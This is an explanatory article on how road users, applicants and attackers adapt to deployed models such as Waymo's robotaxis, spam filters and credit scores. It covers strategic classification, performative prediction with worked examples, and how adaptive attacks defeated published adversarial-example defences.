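# How people and attackers adapt to deployed AI models: self-driving cars and other systems

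## What it means for an environment to respond to a deployed model

A deployed model is a learned system in real use, whose behaviour outsiders can observe and test. Self-driving cars, credit scores, spam filters and navigation apps all rely on such models. The people around a deployed model learn how it reacts and change what they do. Its makers notice the results and change the model, and people then respond to the new version, which creates a feedback loop.

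In a 2009 test, one of Google's self-driving cars could not get through a four-way stop, a junction where all drivers stop and then take turns, according to The Irish Times' *Crashes not the fault of the driverless car, says Google* (2015). The car waited for the other drivers to stop completely, but they kept inching forward to gain an advantage. Google later let its cars inch forward too. Brad Templeton, a consultant who once worked with the Google team, explained in The Robot Report that if a car does not assert its right of way at such a junction, other drivers will take it, even those who arrived later.

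People still do this to the cars of Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project. In a video described in InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos*, Riley Rojas, a driver in Austin, said she goes first at stop signs even when it is the Waymo's turn, because she knows the car will stop. Waymo has been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", a manager there told Bindley (2025) for *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*. He attributed this to busy streets and the disruption that passive cars cause, and did not mention drivers like Rojas.

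### The steps of the loop

1. A company puts a model into public use. By September 2026 Waymo's service covered 14 cities, as reported by Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. That month it gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.
2. Outsiders observe it. They need no access to the software, only a place on the same street.
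3. Some of them respond: they cut in, step out, or put something in front of the car.
4. The response costs somebody something. The cost may be a few seconds at a junction. It may be much worse: Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, describes a passenger left helpless inside a Waymo while people vandalised it.
5. The makers change the model.
6. People meet the changed model, and some of them change their behaviour again.

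The second step is easier with a fleet of self-driving cars than with human drivers, because cars that run the same software behave alike. A habit that works on one Waymo will probably work on the others, whereas what a person learns about one human driver is a poor guide to the next.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a regular procedure for the fifth step. A program called the Critic flags poor driving in driving logs. Engineers generate better alternatives for those moments, train the driving model on them and test the result in simulation. The company releases the new version only after a safety review. Outside pressure prompts some changes. In November 2026 Waymo recalled its robotaxis over their handling of closed freeway lanes and manually controlled junctions. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, notes that the recall was a software update,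 so the cars stayed on the road.

The loop can also stop because the company doesn't respond. A Waymo that gives way to Rojas has avoided a crash, so a program that checks for bad driving may not flag it. If many passengers are each inconvenienced only slightly, the company may have little reason to act.

### Static and adaptive threat models

Security researchers describe the people in step three with a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. In the threat model of *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022), the attacker wants a self-driving car to stop or to give up a manoeuvre it needs to make, and can only add ordinary objects or road users to the car's surroundings.

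A threat model also needs to cover what happens after the defender acts. In a static threat model, the attacks are fixed in advance even if the system changes, whereas in an adaptive one, the attacker chooses what to do after seeing how the system or its defence behaves.

Suppose a company collects 100 altered photographs of stop signs, and its model misreads 40 of them. The company retrains the model, which then misreads only 2. This nearly solves the problem under a static threat model, but an adaptive attacker would study the retrained model and make 100 new photographs to fool it. The model might misread 2 of those, or 70. The company cannot predict which from the first test, because nobody made the original photographs with the retrained model in mind.

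*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-examined nine recent defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that a model misreads them. Seven of the defences relied on an effect that made the usual attacks fail without removing the underlying weakness. New attacks designed with that effect in mind defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. The defences' designers had argued that they would hold against adaptive attackers, so that claim alone guarantees little, and much depends on how hard someone has tried to break the defence.

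Engineers can replay recorded traffic around a new version of the driving software, but the other cars in the recording are "completely indifferent to your actions", as Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) puts it. Waymo therefore also runs simulations in which the surrounding traffic reacts when its car brakes or swerves. These simulations capture reactions within a single encounter. A simulator would also have to include what people learn about the cars beforehand, since Rojas had made up her mind about Waymos before she reached the junction.

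### Changes that do not react to the model

Much of what changes around a deployed model, such as snowfall or repainted lanes, has nothing to do with the model. In November 2026, California barred Waymo from its freeways after the company's cars entered work zones (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). This was a serious failure, but no opponent caused it. Road crews close lanes where the road needs work, and they would have closed the same lanes without Waymo. If Waymo teaches its cars to handle work zones, the crews will not change their work zones in response, so the fix will keep working.

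It is often hard to tell from a single event which kind of change caused it. Qi Alfred Chen, who co-wrote *Too Afraid to Drive*, pointed out in a statement from UC Irvine (2022) that a vehicle cannot distinguish an object left on the road by accident from one put there on purpose. Both can make it drive erratically. Wan and colleagues accept that the failures they study can also occur without an attacker. An attacker can make the same failure happen more often, and at a time and place where it does more damage.

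People can also react to a model without trying to defeat it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on models whose deployment changes the data they later face. One of its examples is a navigation app that recommends the fastest route out of a concert. So many drivers follow the advice that the route jams and the prediction becomes wrong.

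A rough test is whether the surroundings would have been different if the company had deployed another model, or none. The drivers leaving the concert and Rojas pass this test, but the snow does not. An adaptive attacker passes it too, and also has a reason to look for the next weakness once the makers have repaired the last one.

### Inside a driving system

Waymo's self-driving cars use three main kinds of sensor. Cameras can read signs and detect the colour of traffic lights, lidar measures the shape of the surroundings with laser light, and radar tracks speed and works through rain and fog. The cars also carry detailed maps. The perception system uses the sensor data and maps to work out what is around the car, such as a cyclist, a parked van or a red light.

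Planning determines how the car responds to what it perceives. Wan and colleagues describe three layers of planning. Route planning selects the roads, behavioural planning makes decisions such as whether to stop, go or change lanes, and local planning turns each decision into an exact path. Control then moves the steering, brakes and accelerator so that the car follows the path. *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) treats perception as the foundation because planning and control cannot work well if the car perceives the road incorrectly.

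Perception, prediction and planning have become less separate since 2022, when Wan and colleagues described behavioural planning in industry-grade systems as generally based on hand-written rules. Waymo now uses one large learned model that combines the sensor data, predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path, which a separate layer checks before the car takes it. The designs of Tesla and Wayve, two other developers, have much in common with Waymo's, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Waymo's model still produces an explicit record of objects and road layout, so engineers can check separately whether the car had the scene right and whether it made a sensible decision.

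Driver assistance systems and robotaxis use similar technology but are very different products. A driver assistance system steers, brakes or warns while a human driver remains responsible. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes the driver's role as "You Drive, You Monitor", even when the system handles both steering and speed. A robotaxi carries passengers with no human driver. Waymo and Tesla both run robotaxis in the US, and Waymo's drive about seven times as many miles a week as Tesla's, according to *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026).

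Other drivers take advantage of both products. Bill Windsor, a safety expert at the insurer Nationwide, said the adaptive cruise control in his new Volvo kept a safe distance from the car ahead, but drivers in the next lane often tried to squeeze into the space, The Irish Times reported. Traffic researchers use the term "accepted gap" for a space that a driver or pedestrian judges large enough to enter in front of a vehicle.

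Windsor could take over driving from his Volvo. A robotaxi has nobody on board ready to do that, and remote help does not always work. Wan and colleagues describe a Waymo that got stuck and twice called for a remote operator. The help made the problem worse, a road crew came out, and the trip finished more than ten minutes late. People outside the car may also be bolder when it has no driver, since a human driver might be distracted or angry and fail to stop.

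### Deceiving perception and exploiting the driving policy

One way outsiders can act on a driving system is to deliberately cause errors in its perception. Researchers at UC Irvine (2025) altered road signs so that sign recognition systems missed real signs or reported signs that did not exist.

Other people exploit the driving policy, which is how a car turns what it sees into action. Here the car sees correctly and reacts predictably. When Rojas pulls out, the Waymo detects her car and waits to avoid a collision. According to Wan and colleagues, Waymo, Volvo and Uber have reported that human drivers "bullied" their self-driving cars, and Waymo's cars had trouble pulling away from stop signs because passing drivers took advantage of their cautious driving.

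The fixes also differ. Better sensors make deception harder, as does checking one kind of sensor against another. Neither helps against Rojas, who is counting on the Waymo to see her. To discourage her, the company would have to make the car less likely to yield, which could endanger someone who steps into the road by mistake.

Caution also has drawbacks. Fortune (2015) reported that Google's cars had been in 16 minor accidents by 2015, and that in 12 of them a human driver had rear-ended the Google car, possibly because it drove too cautiously. Donald Norman, who directed the Design Lab at the University of California, San Diego, thought the cars were "too safe". "They have to learn to be aggressive in the right amount," he said in The Irish Times, adding that the right amount depends on the culture.

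Some cases are hard to classify as either deception or exploitation. When someone puts a traffic cone in front of a robotaxi, the car correctly detects a cone, but there are no roadworks. A false obstacle, which is an image or harmless object that makes a car brake or stop, can fall into either category. It deceives the car's perception if the car mistakes a picture for a person, but exploits its driving policy if the car correctly identifies a real object and stops for it unnecessarily.

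Observers cannot always tell why a self-driving car failed. The screen inside the stranded Waymo showed the surroundings correctly, so Wan and colleagues suspected a planning fault, but they could not be certain because there was no official report on the cause.

### Who responds, and what evidence they leave

Ordinary road users mostly want to save time. They have nothing against the company, and many would not think they were exploiting anything. Each act is trivial, and almost nobody records it. Rojas is unusual only because she posted a video. Her account shows that the behaviour exists, but not how common it is. Researchers need traffic records to find that out, or experiments in which volunteers meet a car that always yields.

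Pranksters test self-driving cars to see what they will do. In *Tesla Cybercab Challenged by Idiot*, Herger (2026) writes about a person who challenged one of Tesla's robotaxis. He also recalls that Kyle Vogt, the founder of the robotaxi company Cruise, had a series of videos of people, some of them possibly drunk, jumping in front of Cruise's cars to test them. Such videos show that people do this, but not how often, because they leave out everyone who walked past.

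Protesters want to stop the service or draw attention to a grievance, and their actions appear in police reports and news stories. Their motives can be hard to establish. In the autumn of 2026, a man in Denver repeatedly trapped Waymos with traffic cones. His car was registered to a company that supplies Lyft drivers, which suggests a commercial grudge, but Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, calls his motives "hazy".

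Fraudsters want money and matter more for other deployed models than for cars. The closest example to fraud in Kehrenberg and colleagues is a loan applicant who changes payment patterns to get a better score from a bank's model. Much of this behaviour is legal, and some of it may make the applicant a safer borrower. Lenders and public agencies hold many records of it, so field data from outside traffic can show responses that street incidents cannot.

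Researchers look for weaknesses so that makers can fix them. Their evidence is the cleanest, because it comes from computer tests and trials with real vehicles in which the inputs are known and success rates are measured. But researchers also choose the system and the conditions, and a successful attack on a test course does not show that anyone outside the laboratory would try it.

Researchers have also studied some parts of these systems far more than others. *SoK* (2022), a review of attacks on the AI in self-driving cars, found that more than 86% of existing studies targeted perception and none covered prediction or planning. Those studies therefore barely covered the kind of behaviour that Google encountered at the four-way stop in 2009.

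None of these groups shows the whole loop. That requires measuring how people behave before and after a known change to the model, and the company has the details of the change. For example, Waymo's cars began to roll forward at crosswalks before pedestrians had fully cleared the road. William Riggs, an engineering professor, studied the new behaviour by riding in the cars, and SFist (2025) reported that the full extent of the changes was unknown.

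## Mathematical models of a classifier whose subjects respond to it

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into groups, such as spam and legitimate email. Its designers usually assume that new cases will resemble the ones it was trained on. This assumption fails when people rewrite their emails or rearrange their finances in response to the classifier. Computer scientists have worked on the problem since at least 2004, mostly using game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide.

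### A spam filter and a spammer

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated spam filtering as a game between two players. The filter's designer gains from sorting mail correctly and loses from mistakes, and loses more by blocking a legitimate email than by letting spam through. The spammer gains when spam gets past the filter but loses something with every change to a message, since too many changes make it useless for selling. In this model, ordinary senders do not respond to the filter.

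The designer first trains an ordinary filter on mail that nobody has tampered with. The spammer then looks for the change that would get each blocked message through with the least effort, and makes it if the delivery is worth that effort. The designer can work out the same changes and adjusts the filter to allow for them. For each incoming email, the adjusted filter adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages that the spammer would have turned into that email. The filter therefore treats an innocent-looking email as more suspicious if it looks the way disguised spam would.

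Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. With the lightest penalty for blocking legitimate mail, the ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages. When a simulated spammer added words to the spam, the ordinary filter missed all 481 messages and the adjusted filter missed 93. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the adjusted one missed 164.

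These are large improvements, but the designer in the test knew the spammer's costs and payoffs exactly. The spammer also planned only against the ordinary filter and could not respond to the adjusted one, as an adaptive attacker would.

When the researchers ran a simplified version of the game for many rounds, the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels instead of settling. The spammer added words typical of legitimate mail. The retrained filter then linked those words with spam, so the spammer dropped them. The next filter learned from spam without those words and treated them as legitimate again, so the spammer went back to using them.

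### Applicants who know the rule

Many people adapt to a classifier because they want a good result, not to attack it, and some of them deserve that result. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, give the example of a school that selects pupils with a statistical model. Children from homes with many books tend to do better at school, so the number of books is a useful predictor. Once parents know that the model uses this number, they can buy an attic full of books that nobody reads. Economists call this Goodhart's law: a measure stops being useful when people aim at it.

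In the model of Hardt and colleagues, the designer publishes a rule f, which gives +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. An applicant starts with features x and can change them to x′ at a cost of c(x, x′). The applicant chooses the x′ that maximises

f(x′) − c(x, x′).

This choice is the applicant's best response, meaning the action that serves them best given what the other side does. A rejected applicant gains 2 by being accepted, so they will change their features only if the changes needed for acceptance cost less than 2. The designer wants the rule to classify people correctly by their original features, but the rule receives only the changed ones.

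Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower responds. The designer leads, so the best rule has to allow for the response. In an example from *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020), people are qualified if they have at least 50 points. If nobody could change their score, a cut-off of 50 would be perfect. If people will raise their score by up to two points to get accepted, a cut-off of 50 would let in unqualified people who started at 48 or 49. A cut-off of 52 would then be perfect, because those who started at 50 or 51 can reach it and those who started lower will not try. However, the qualified people who started at 50 or 51 would have to make an effort to be accepted.

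The difficulty of finding the best rule depends on the costs of changing features. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient method for cases where each set of features can be assigned a number, and the cost of moving from one set to another is the difference between their numbers. The designer can then rank applicants by that number and only needs to choose a cut-off. The rule gives little weight to features that are easy to change, such as the number of books. When costs can take any form, no efficient method can get reliably close to the best rule unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

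Hardt and colleagues also tried their method on 7,076 short reviews, half of them spam, from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They deliberately gave the method different costs from the ones that determined how their simulated spammers responded. The method still beat a standard classifier, even when the spammers changed their reviews only a little. This suggests that a designer can manage with a rough estimate of the costs. A formula produced every response, so the test does not show that real spammers would respond the same way.

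A designer could also try to keep the rule secret, but Hardt and colleagues do not consider this reliable, because information leaks and outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) models people who do not know the rule and have to estimate it from the data they have. This is closer to the situation of someone facing a robotaxi.

### Data that depend on the model

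*Performative Prediction*, by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020, revised 2021), made the theory much more general. Its framework does not require a list of costs and benefits for each person. A model has parameters θ, which are the numbers learned in training, such as the weight a credit score gives to debt. After a company deploys the model, people and institutions react, and the data the company then sees have a distribution D(θ). The distribution map is the function from θ to D(θ).

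Strategic classification is the special case in which D(θ) results from everyone's best response. The map D(θ) also covers changes that nobody intends. For example, if a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default, it may charge a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely.

A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on one case, z. The performative risk is the average loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

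PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z from D(θ).

Performative risk is harder to minimise than ordinary error, because changing the model's parameters θ changes the data as well as the predictions. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if retraining it on the data that results from deploying it would give the same model.

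Companies commonly deal with changing data by retraining. In the theory, each round of retraining finds the parameters with the lowest average loss on data collected while the current model is deployed. The company deploys those parameters, the data change again, and it retrains. If this process settles, it settles on a stable model.

### When retraining settles

Suppose a bank predicts an average loss of θ dollars per loan and sets interest rates accordingly. The actual average loss would be $10 if the bank predicted zero, and each dollar of predicted loss adds ε dollars, so the mean loss is 10 + εθ dollars. The penalty for a prediction error is its square (squared loss), so the best single prediction is the mean, and each retraining sets θ to the current mean. The table starts from θ = 0.

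| Retraining | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1.2 | ε = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 22 | 0 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 36.4 | 10 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 53.68 | 0 |

With ε = 0.5, the model's prediction approaches 20, and each round halves the remaining distance. A prediction of 20 is correct because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. With ε = 1.2, each correction changes the outcome by more than the correction itself, so the model never settles. A stable prediction exists at −50, but each retraining moves the model further from it. With ε = −1, people do the opposite of what the model predicts, as when drivers avoid a road because an app says it will be busy. The prediction then alternates forever, much like Dalvi and colleagues' spam filter.

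Perdomo and colleagues proved a general condition under which retraining settles:

ε < γ/β.

- ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If two models differ by some amount, their data differ by at most ε times that amount. The difference between two sets of data is the average distance that one would have to move its points to turn it into the other.
- β measures smoothness. It limits how quickly the slope of the loss function can change when the parameters or the data change.
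- γ measures strong convexity. It is a minimum for how sharply the loss function curves upwards around its lowest point, like the sides of a bowl.

The proof follows a change in the parameters through one round of retraining. If the parameters change by 1, the data move by at most ε, which changes the slope of the average loss by at most εβ. Because the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least γ, its lowest point moves by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is below 1, any two starting points get closer together with every round, and retraining converges on a single stable model. For squared loss, β and γ are equal, so the condition is |ε| < 1.

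The bank's model can still take a long time to settle. It comes within one cent of its final value after 11 rounds when ε = 0.5, but takes 88 rounds when ε = 0.9, and in each round the bank has to deploy a model and wait for people to react.

Perdomo and colleagues simulated retraining with 18,357 records from a public credit-scoring dataset. A model predicted who would default, and simulated borrowers changed three of their ten features to lower their predicted risk: how much of their available credit they used, how many credit lines they had open and how many property loans they had. In this simulation, ε set how easily borrowers could change these features, so a larger ε meant bigger changes. Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and did not converge when it was large.

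Only one of the values tested, ε = 0.01, met the condition, yet retraining also settled at others. So although meeting the condition guarantees that retraining will settle, it may also settle for a company that doesn't meet it. But Perdomo and colleagues also showed that the condition can't be weakened in general. For any β and γ, there are data and a loss function for which retraining never settles once ε reaches γ/β.

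When retraining fails to find a stable model, other methods are unlikely to find one efficiently in general. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved that just past the threshold, finding even an approximately stable model is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by switching alone. Nobody knows an efficient way to find a Nash equilibrium for games in general. The result holds even with squared loss and data that shift in proportion to the parameters. It concerns the hardest cases with many parameters, so it does not conflict with the bank example, which simple algebra solves.

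A designer can also penalize large parameters to raise γ until the model meets the condition. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that a strong penalty may eliminate the desirable stable models.

### Why a stable model may not be the best

In the bank example, the stable model is also the best one if only the mean of the data changes. Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that the two can differ. Before each toss, the model receives a feature that is either +1 or −1. When the feature is +1, the model predicts heads with probability ½ + θ, and the real probability is ½ + μ + εθ, where μ is the coin's own bias and εθ is the effect of the prediction. When the feature is −1, the same formulas apply to tails. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε), and the best model has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

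When μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, the stable model predicts a 75% probability of heads, which is correct, and its average squared error is 0.1875. The best model predicts 83% when the real probability is only 77%, yet its average squared error is slightly lower, at 0.1833, because its exaggerated prediction makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. If the designer retrained this model, the exaggeration would disappear and the error would rise.

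The stable and optimal models are close together when people react weakly. Perdomo and colleagues proved that the distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is how quickly the loss can change with the data. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that a stable model is also much easier to recognise than an optimal one. A designer can check for stability by retraining once on the data that the model brings about. To check for optimality, the designer would have to compare the model with every other possible model, each on the data it would bring about.

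A model is optimal only for the loss function that its designer chose. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe US school districts that predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate, so that schools can help them. If the help works, many of those predictions turn out wrong, which is what the schools want. A loss function that measured only prediction error would penalise the model when these pupils graduated.

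### Why the speed of each side matters

Strategic classification assumes that the designer moves first and people respond immediately. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) showed that the order depends on how often each side updates. The slower side leads because the faster side has time to respond fully between the slower side's moves.

They use spam filtering to explain this. If a filter stays in place for months, spammers can study it and write the emails that are most likely to get through. But suppose the designer retrains the filter every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week. Beating today's filter then helps the spammers little, since a new one will soon replace it. They do better to choose emails that will result in a favourable new filter, which makes them the leader and the designer the follower.

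People already try to influence fast algorithms in this way. Zrnic and colleagues cite research on ride-hailing drivers who sometimes log off together. The platform's pricing algorithm reacts to the apparent shortage by raising fares, and the drivers then log back on.

Both sides can be better off when the designer follows than when the designer leads. In one of Zrnic and colleagues' examples, a model predicts an outcome from people's features, which people can shift to get a higher prediction. Suppose they can shift by up to 2 units and the true relationship between features and outcome has a strength of 1. If the designer leads, people shift by the full 2 units, which raises their average prediction by 0.4 and leaves the model's loss 0.4 above the unavoidable minimum. If the people lead, they shift by only 1 unit, their average prediction rises by 0.5, and the model's extra loss falls to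 0.25.

When people lead, they shift their features less, because a larger shift would make the features less informative, so the retrained model would give them less weight. This requires everyone to act as a group, since one applicant among thousands has almost no effect on the next version of a model and so has little reason to hold back. The example also relies on two simplifications: everyone shifts by the same amount, and the model has no constant term that could cancel the shift.

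Zrnic and colleagues point out that when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, moving second is never worse. A designer who faces determined attackers therefore has reason to update quickly. An email company can do this more easily than a robotaxi company. Waymo releases new driving software only after a safety review, while a driver who notices that Waymos always wait can change habits the same day. So Waymo probably moves first, and has to consider how people will respond to a version before releasing it.

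### Who pays for a stricter rule

In the example with the cut-off of 52, the designer got a perfect classifier, but the people at 50 and 51 had to change to be accepted. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) studies the cost of such changes and defines the social burden of a rule as the average cost of getting accepted among people who deserve acceptance. This cost is zero for those who already pass. For the others, it is the cost of the least costly change that would get them accepted, even if they decide it is not worth making.

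Milli and colleagues assume that reaching a better position takes more effort and reaching a worse one takes none. Every rule then works like a cut-off on the probability of a good outcome, such as repaying a loan. The most accurate cut-off is 50% if nobody changes their features, but a higher one may be more accurate if people do. The social burden never falls as the cut-off rises, and any cut-off more accurate than the 50% one has a higher burden. Of the rules a sensible institution would consider, the most accurate is the most burdensome.

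Milli and colleagues suggest that many institutions should choose a rule between strict and lax. For example, an aid organisation may use a model to decide where to send help after a natural disaster. A strict rule would burden people who are already in trouble, while a lax one would waste supplies on people who exaggerate their needs.

A stricter rule can also affect some groups more than others. Suppose two groups are alike except that every change takes the second group 50% more effort. The second group's burden is then 50% higher at any cut-off, so the absolute gap between the groups widens as the burden grows. A gap can arise even when the same change takes both groups equal effort, if deserving people in one group tend to start with lower scores.

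In 301,536 US credit scores, Milli and colleagues found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. When they assumed that each extra point takes everyone the same amount of money or effort, the gap in burden between the two groups grew as the cut-off rose. The study gives good reason to expect a gap, but it can't show how large the gap is in dollars or hours because that amount was assumed, not measured.

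Robotaxi companies face a similar choice. Cars that yield less may discourage people from cutting in, but they may also make cautious pedestrians wait longer.

### Costs, rationality and smooth responses

A designer rarely knows how hard it is for people to change. Chen, Tang and colleagues note in *Model Transferability with Responsive Decision Subjects* (2023) that people's aims are hard to describe accurately and that people may not respond rationally. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) studies a designer who publishes a new rule in each round and sees how people respond. It compares the designer's results with those the best single rule would have achieved, given how people would have responded to it. A designer can learn this way, but people are subject to poor rules in the meantime.

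Performative prediction does not need individual costs, but the designer still has to know something about ε. A company sees only how people react to the models it has deployed. If it has released three similar versions, it knows little about how people would react to a very different one.

Designers would prefer to deal with the response before release. Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov (2025), in *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity*, asked when this is possible using only data from before deployment. In one example, an app predicts whether a road will be busy. If it predicts heavy traffic, some drivers stay away, and the probability of heavy traffic falls by a fixed proportion. If that proportion is 30%, a probability of 80% becomes 56%. Kirev and colleagues proved that if the designer knows the effect and it has this simple linear form, any type of classifier that can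 learn the ordinary problem can learn this one too. If the effect could be anything, learning is impossible. Whether learning is possible therefore depends on how much the designer knows about the response, which may be very little for a new product.

The assumption that people act rationally is less plausible in some theories than in others. Strategic classification assumes that people find their best response to the classifier, which Milli and colleagues themselves consider unlikely. People often learn slowly and from each other. For example, Milli and colleagues mention self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to share ways of gaming Amazon's book recommendations. Milli and colleagues suggest that an institution could raise its cut-off gradually, as people get better at gaming it.

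Performative prediction does not require people to be rational, but its basic form assumes they react to each model as if it were the first one ever deployed, as Kehrenberg and colleagues explain. Real people remember earlier versions. Someone who has learned to cut in front of robotaxis may keep doing so for months after an update makes the cars more assertive, and a company that measured the response in the first week would get the wrong answer. Researchers have developed versions of the theory that include memory, but the convergence condition above applies to the basic version.

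The condition also requires smooth responses, meaning that a small change to the model causes only a small change in the data. Perdomo and colleagues give an example where this fails, in which the outcome is 0 if the model predicts ½ or more and 1 if it predicts less. Retraining then jumps between 0 and 1 forever, and no stable model exists. One person's response is often this abrupt, since a driver either pulls out or waits. A whole population may still respond smoothly if people differ, because when a car becomes slightly more assertive, only the drivers who were nearly undecided change their decisions. But if thousands of people learn of the same weakness at once from a video, the response could be sudden.

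Some changes people make in response to a classifier are real improvements. Chen and colleagues describe an applicant with $20,000 in savings and $40,000 of debt. The bank's model penalises debt more than it rewards savings, so the applicant uses all the savings to pay off half the debt. Hardt and colleagues' model would treat this as gaming, since the correct decision in that model is based on people's original features. In Chen and colleagues' version, the applicant may have become a safer borrower. Which view is right depends on the feature. A smaller debt is easier to repay, but unread books do not help a child at school. Only data on real borrowers' outcomes can show how often each view applies.

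### Applicants and attackers

Hardt and colleagues rejected earlier models in which one side's gain was always the other's loss, because both sides can gain from the same decision. A bank wants to approve a loan applicant who would repay, and when a good student gets into a good college, both benefit. By contrast, the spammer in Dalvi and colleagues' model profits only when the filter makes a mistake.

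Ordinary road users are more like the applicant, because neither they nor the company wants a crash. A pedestrian weighs the time saved against the risk when deciding whether to step in front of a car that always yields. But someone who sets out to strand a robotaxi wants the outcome the company is trying to prevent.

This difference limits what a designer can achieve. A bank can reward changes that make applicants safer borrowers, such as paying off debt, and it benefits when they respond. A robotaxi company has no similarly useful behavior to reward in people who try to strand its cars, so it can only make stranding them harder or less rewarding. That may not be enough if an attacker cares more about stopping the car than about the effort involved.

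Attackers are also harder to describe in advance. Models of strategic classification start from a fixed list of features and a cost for changing each one, but an attacker can look for something that is not on the list. Dalvi and colleagues expected that classifiers facing attackers would always need regular human maintenance, because attackers are resourceful and unpredictable. They wanted to make it easier for the people doing that maintenance to add new features.

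In principle, performative prediction also covers hostile attackers. Kehrenberg and colleagues count adversarial attacks as a special case, in which D(θ) contains the inputs after the attacker has altered them. But the convergence condition may be of little help, because an attacker can respond to a small repair by switching to a completely different weakness, which changes the data sharply even though the model has barely changed. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* allows for the worst possible sequence of people, but each of them still chooses a best response.

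Performative risk is also an average over all cases. An average is more suitable for a bank, which can absorb a few bad loans if most of its decisions are good, than for a robotaxi company. If a car drives normally on a million trips but an attacker once makes it stop in front of a lorry, the average hardly changes. To account for this, the company would have to assign that event an enormous loss or test for the worst case separately.

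## Computer tests of defences against fixed and adaptive attackers

Researchers often test defences on image classifiers, because they can run the attacker and the defender on the same computer. The attacker takes a photograph that the model classifies correctly and looks for a small change that makes the model misclassify it. To find one, the attacker usually uses the model's gradient, which shows how slightly changing each pixel would affect the model's error. The attacker changes every pixel in the direction that increases the error, recomputes the gradient and repeats.

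A defence can block this search without fixing the model's weakness. Suppose a developer rounds every pixel's colour to one of a few levels before the image reaches the model. A slight change in a pixel usually leaves the rounded colour the same, so the gradient is zero and gives the search no direction. Images that fool the model still exist, and an attacker who knows about the rounding can adapt the search to find them. Athalye and colleagues call this effect obfuscated gradients and found it in most of the defences they re-examined in 2018.

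A defence can also do well simply because its designers have already seen the attack, as with the retrained stop-sign model described earlier. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that training on samples of an attack works when the attacker's method does not depend on the defender's model, because the method then keeps producing the same kind of input.

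### Combining several attacks

A tester who has several attacks can combine their results in two ways. Let f(a(x)) be 1 if the model still classifies image x correctly after attack a, and 0 if it does not. The tester can work out the model's accuracy under each attack and report the lowest. Or the tester can pick the most damaging attack for each image separately and then take the average. The second figure is never higher than the first:

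mean over x of [min over a of f(a(x))] ≤ min over a of [mean over x of f(a(x))].

Suppose that, in a set of ten images, attack A fools the model on images 1 to 4 and attack B fools it on images 3 to 7. The model's accuracy is 60% under A and 50% under B. An attacker who can choose between them for each image fools the model on images 1 to 7, which lowers its accuracy to 30%. Accuracy under this kind of attacker can never be higher than under the best single attack, because the attacker can still use that attack on every image where it works.

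Athalye and colleagues recommend the image-by-image figure. They add that designers who change a defence after an adaptive test need a new adaptive attack to test the changed version.

### Image classifiers in 2018 and 2020

The 2018 study covered nine defences from a single conference, and the designers of each claimed that it would withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Athalye and colleagues left out two others that came with mathematical proofs. The table gives results for three of the seven defences that relied on obfuscated gradients, including two versions of one of them. The attacker could change each colour value by about 3% of its range, too little for people to notice.

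| Defence | Claimed accuracy under attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Coding each colour value as a series of steps | 50% | 0% |
| The same, with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Moving each image closer to typical images | 46% | 9% |
| Resizing and padding each image at random | 32.8% | 0% |

Of the other four, two fell to 0%, one fell to 5%, and one, tested on handwritten digits, fell to 55%. The designers of the random resizing had considered a stronger attack but dismissed it as computationally impossible.

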